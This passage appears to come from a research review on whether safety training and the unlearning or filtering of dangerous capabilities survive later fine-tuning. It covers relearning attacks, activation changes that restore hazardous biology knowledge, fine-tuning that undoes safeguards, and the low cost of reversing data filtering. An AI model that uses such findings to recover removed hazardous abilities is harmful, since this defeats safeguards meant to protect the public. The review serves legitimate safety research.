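However, the derivation treats all the data as one collection, while real training happens in stages. Later training does not reuse the pretraining data, so the amount of that data can matter only through its effect on the weights. Behaviour from pretraining can also disappear quickly, as it did in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments.

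The amount of safety data can't fully explain how long its effects last, because in the similarity experiments, sets of 5,000 examples gave different results depending on which examples they contained. The return to unsafe behaviour was incomplete. After training on 52,000 instruction examples, nearly seven times the number of safety examples, the 7B model with the full safety set gave unsafe answers to 32% of prompts, compared with 55% for the model without safety data.

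An apparent return to pretrained behavior may also be a response to the new data. Instruction examples nearly always show the assistant doing what the user asks, so a model may learn from them to comply more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether other behaviors of the base model also return, such as following a question with more questions instead of an answer.

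### Moving safety training earlier

If a large safety–pretraining distance makes safeguards fragile, developers could reduce it by putting safety material into pretraining. Raising its share from one text in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would reduce the KL divergence of the safety data from the pretraining data from 11.5 to 6.9. It would also give the model more time to build its other features around the safety material. (Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining is a separate approach, which aims to prevent an ability instead of controlling its use.)

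Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this idea on small models. The most effective method marked passages as good or bad during pretraining, so the model learned to tell them apart and could later produce only the good kind. Models trained this way produced less unwanted text than models that had ordinary pretraining and learned to avoid such text only in fine-tuning. This result concerns the models' behaviour and doesn't show whether their internal features differed.

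Developers can also train a finished model on documents that resemble pretraining data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of Claude on documents about its constitution, a statement of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Both kinds of document improved the model's behaviour. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

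The data most similar to the test thus produced the narrowest improvement. This may be because a model can do well on such data by recognising familiar cases, much as the counting models did well by adding 1 to an old count, but that shortcut doesn't help in a different situation. Advice and stories cover more situations, so a model may fit them better by learning a general disposition than by learning a collection of special cases.

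This kind of success is not yet typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Better generalisation is evidence that a behaviour is broader, but a behaviour can be broad without deeper features. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on many subjects just by giving more weight to a persona it learned in pretraining. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest this can happen with bad behaviour, and in those experiments the broad effect was easy to reverse. A broad improvement from training on constitution documents or stories could be just as easy to reverse. To find out, researchers would need to train models that had early or late safety training on the same later task, then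 compare how long their good behaviour lasts and what happens to the features behind it.

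## Capabilities that survive attempts to remove them

Developers sometimes try to delete a dangerous ability instead of training the model to refuse, so that later training can't recover it. Checking whether the deletion worked is hard, because a model whose knowledge is only suppressed can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

### Telling a hidden ability from an absent one

The usual test is reverse fine-tuning, which retrains the model on the removed capability to see whether it learns faster than an otherwise similar model that never had it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described a similar effect in 1885, when he found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

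Suppose a developer trains a model to stop understanding Portuguese, then measures how much training on Portuguese it takes to restore the model's old accuracy. The step counts in this table are invented.

| Starting point | Steps to reach the old accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model that once understood Portuguese | 200 |
| Untrained network | 10,000 |
| Model with the same pretraining, including Spanish, but no Portuguese | 250 |

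The first model needs 98% fewer steps than the untrained network, but only 20% fewer than the model that knows Spanish. Most of its speed therefore comes from related knowledge, since a model with features for Spanish words and grammar can reuse many of them for Portuguese. If the model that knows Spanish had needed 1,000 steps, surviving knowledge of Portuguese would be a much better explanation for the first model's speed.

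Related knowledge can make learning very fast in real models too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights after removing the fifth of its text with the most medical content, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or 0.0005% of the number used in pretraining, it predicted medical papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. The model probably needed mainly to learn the style of medical papers and apply the biology it already knew, although some medical text may have escaped the filter.

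*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Networks retrained from scratch without one class of images scored zero on that class, but a relearning method raised their accuracy to as much as 89.4%. The same method reached at most 65.3% in networks that had learned the class and then had it removed by one unlearning method. Because networks that never saw the class can score higher, the 65.3% does not by itself show that the unlearned networks kept hidden knowledge of it.

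Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used better controls. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. After a switch from German to French, the models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the German recordings were shuffled at random (25.4%). When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than models trained on English before French.

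For every 100 steps the French-only models needed, the models that had previously learned German needed about 86, and those that had learned a related language needed about 98. Most of the advantage therefore came from earlier exposure to German itself. Exchanging the earliest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than exchanging later ones, so the surviving traces were mainly in the features for basic sounds. A saving of 14% also means that the models had to relearn most of their German, so an ability can be partly hidden and partly absent.

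The result depends on when researchers compare the models. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models relearned old associations faster than comparable new ones in every run, but the lead was largest early and vanished as both approached their maximum. The children's-story models that had lost their plot twists also had an early lead over a control, which caught up by the end.

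### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) built a cleaner comparison by making a model with the ability and a model without it give nearly identical answers. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on texts in both languages until the difference was close to zero, and trained a new network with random weights to do the same.

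All three models then trained on Korean. The formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. Its outputs had given no sign of this advantage, so the advantage must have come from what the earlier training left in its weights.

The bilingual model also had twice as much pretraining as the English-only one, which might have helped it learn any task faster. But the same pattern appeared in an arithmetic experiment, where both models trained for the same number of steps and only one was trained on multiplication and division. Like other relearning tests, the comparison does not show whether the old features stayed intact or moved a short distance.

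### Testing facts that retraining cannot teach

Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge from a model. Retraining the model on that knowledge to check whether it survived can teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. They count unlearning as successful for a fact only if the resulting weights contain no information about the answer.

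Learning when a treaty was signed does not reveal when an unrelated company was founded. If a model can no longer give either date correctly, and retraining it on the treaty date also restores the company date, the company date must still have been in the weights. Retraining has reversed a general tendency to withhold or scramble such answers.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B:

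- Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely and keeps other text likely.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject.
- The remaining method trains the model on wrong answers.

They removed knowledge of historical dates, general academic subjects and potentially dangerous science, and allowed each method to lower accuracy on other material by at most 5%. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the removed questions and tested it on the rest. Their recovery rate is

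accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The questions have four options, so guessing alone gives a positive rate. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which recovers about 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Most of the knowledge had survived, even after correcting for guessing.

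The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, which would be a score below 31.5% if the original model scored 90%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods left little that the test could detect.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test works when the knowledge is known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving them. This left the first half unchanged, so the second round of training could only add a wrapper that hid the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

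Failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence. If unlearning hid each fact in a different way, exposing some would not expose the others. The test also does not suit general skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### Unlearning in 2026

Later work has not overturned this result. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods lack robustness and that the reasons are poorly understood. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues changed an unlearned model's activations but none of its weights. The model's accuracy on a biology test returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Because its weights did not change, the model could not have relearned the answers.

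Removed knowledge can also return after training on harmless data. In an earlier benchmark, this happened most when the new data shared a topic with the removed data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the benchmark's data sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When they equalized the number of steps, most of the effect of topic disappeared.

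Researchers then removed a model's knowledge of some fictional authors. Training the model on questions about other authors with the same sentence structure restored more of the lost answers than training it on questions about other facts concerning the original authors. This could happen if unlearning mainly added a wrapper, a learned habit of not answering one form of question, over knowledge the model still had. Training on that form would then weaken the habit for every author. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the removal last longer, which fits this explanation.

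### Models that never learned the ability

A developer can filter the pretraining data so that a model never learns the features that would later need removing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing the 8% to 9% of documents that contained several terms linked to potentially dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about that subject and about as well on other subjects.

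The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles, which were not about that subject, quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles activations on dangerous topics, but it did not improve the filtered models' answers. The scrambling safeguard had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models apparently lacked it.

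The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a passage in the prompt contained it. Filtering had removed facts but not the general features a model needs to read and apply a biology text. Adding the scrambling safeguard to a filtered model prevented it from using such passages, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

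They also suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Facts about a specialised subject come from few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text. Models pretrained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour.

Even for knowledge, 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the models' pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming suitable training data are available. O'Brien and colleagues expect those data to be the main obstacle, and note that a related set of texts and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

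Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering pretraining data for models that predict protein sequences. Removing viral proteins lowered performance on those proteins and hardly affected performance on others. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, to about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 3,000 times the 100,000 that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed. Differences in the models, subjects and measures may each explain part of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which improves as soon as the model learns their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model has to learn more or less one by one. How durable filtering appears therefore depends on how recovery is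 measured.

### Making an ability harder to learn

Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text each model needed afterward to match an unfiltered model's predictions. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and the third method applies RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

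| Method | 113 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model of 1 billion weights needed 20 times as much text as the one that had only been filtered. This complicates the test for hidden abilities, because a suppressed model can learn something more slowly than a model that was never taught it. The effect weakens with longer fine-tuning, after which the suppressed models scored about the same on medical questions as models with token filtering.

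*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that token filtering removes an ability with less harm to other abilities than document filtering does, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to designated weights during pretraining so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. The removal withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning did, but the method makes training less efficient.

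### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Filtering requires a developer to find the unwanted material before pretraining. Lee and colleagues offer an alternative for models that have already learned it. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then train a new network with random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The new network reuses none of the old model's weights, and if the old model's outputs no longer show the unwanted ability, imitating them provides little training signal for features that support it.

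The distilled networks relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from a model that could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems after unlearning, and distillation can pass on whatever unlearning fails to suppress.

Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They shrank its weights, added random noise and trained it to imitate the undamaged version. With more damage, the ability returned more slowly, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the method worked as well as filtering the data and retraining from scratch, and used 60% to 80% of the computation. The gradual improvement suggests that the hidden ability did not depend on a few easily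 disrupted weights.

The method was less successful on Gemma 2 2B, which Google had pretrained. It slowed the return of dangerous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

### A commercial example

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports on an attempt to limit a much larger open-weight model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

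The remaining 81% could have several sources. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having the same base as its predecessor and differing mainly in later training. If so, removing material from the later stage would not remove what the base had already learned about hacking. The model could also rely on general programming skill, because finding a flaw to exploit is much like finding one to fix. The filter may also have missed some of the material.

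The drop of 9.5 points is equally ambiguous, because the model may know less about attacks or may have had less practice in applying what it knows. A test score doesn't show whether features are missing or only reweighted. To find out, researchers would need at least a similar model whose entire training excluded cyberattacks, and they would have to compare how quickly the two models learn the removed material.

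### Whether closeness to pretraining matters

If fine-tuning leaves features from pretraining mostly intact, knowledge well established in pretraining should be the hardest to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this most directly in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. Tenfold repetition reduces the KL divergence between a set of biographies and the pretraining data by about ln 10, or 2.3.

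By the end of pretraining, the models answered questions about frequent and rare biographies about equally well, with around 80% accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues then trained them to stop answering questions about one group or the other. In one typical case, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete the original biographies, it kept about 20 points more accuracy on the frequent ones than on the rare ones.

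Starting competence was nearly the same for both groups, so it can't easily explain this difference. Larger models showed a wider gap between the questions they no longer answered and the biographies they could still complete. Frequent facts were also harder to remove from OLMo-7B, a language model whose pretraining data is public. In that data, the frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. However, well-known facts differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how many related facts the model knows.

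This is evidence about resistance to removal, but Krishnan and colleagues did not measure how fast the facts return. Deeb and Roger found that knowledge from pretraining came back more fully than knowledge from fine-tuning, but they compared different kinds of facts, and only one set came from fine-tuning. More exposure doesn't always leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language pairs that Plantinga and colleagues tested, the trace of the first language peaked after a moderate amount of training and then slowly declined.

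Closeness between abilities has a clearer effect on how much removing one harms another. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents did the most damage in biology, the subject that shares the most with medicine. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 but on general questions by only 0.03. Adding suppression brought the increases to 0.59 and 0.16.

None of these studies measured how an ability's distance from the pretraining data affects how quickly it returns. Researchers would need a control model at every distance that was never taught the ability, because abilities close to the pretraining data are also easier to learn for the first time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nearby ability returns in 100 steps and a control learns it in 150, while a distant ability returns in 1,000 steps and a control needs 3,000. The nearby ability returns ten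 times as fast, but its earlier training saves only a third of the steps, compared with two-thirds for the distant one.
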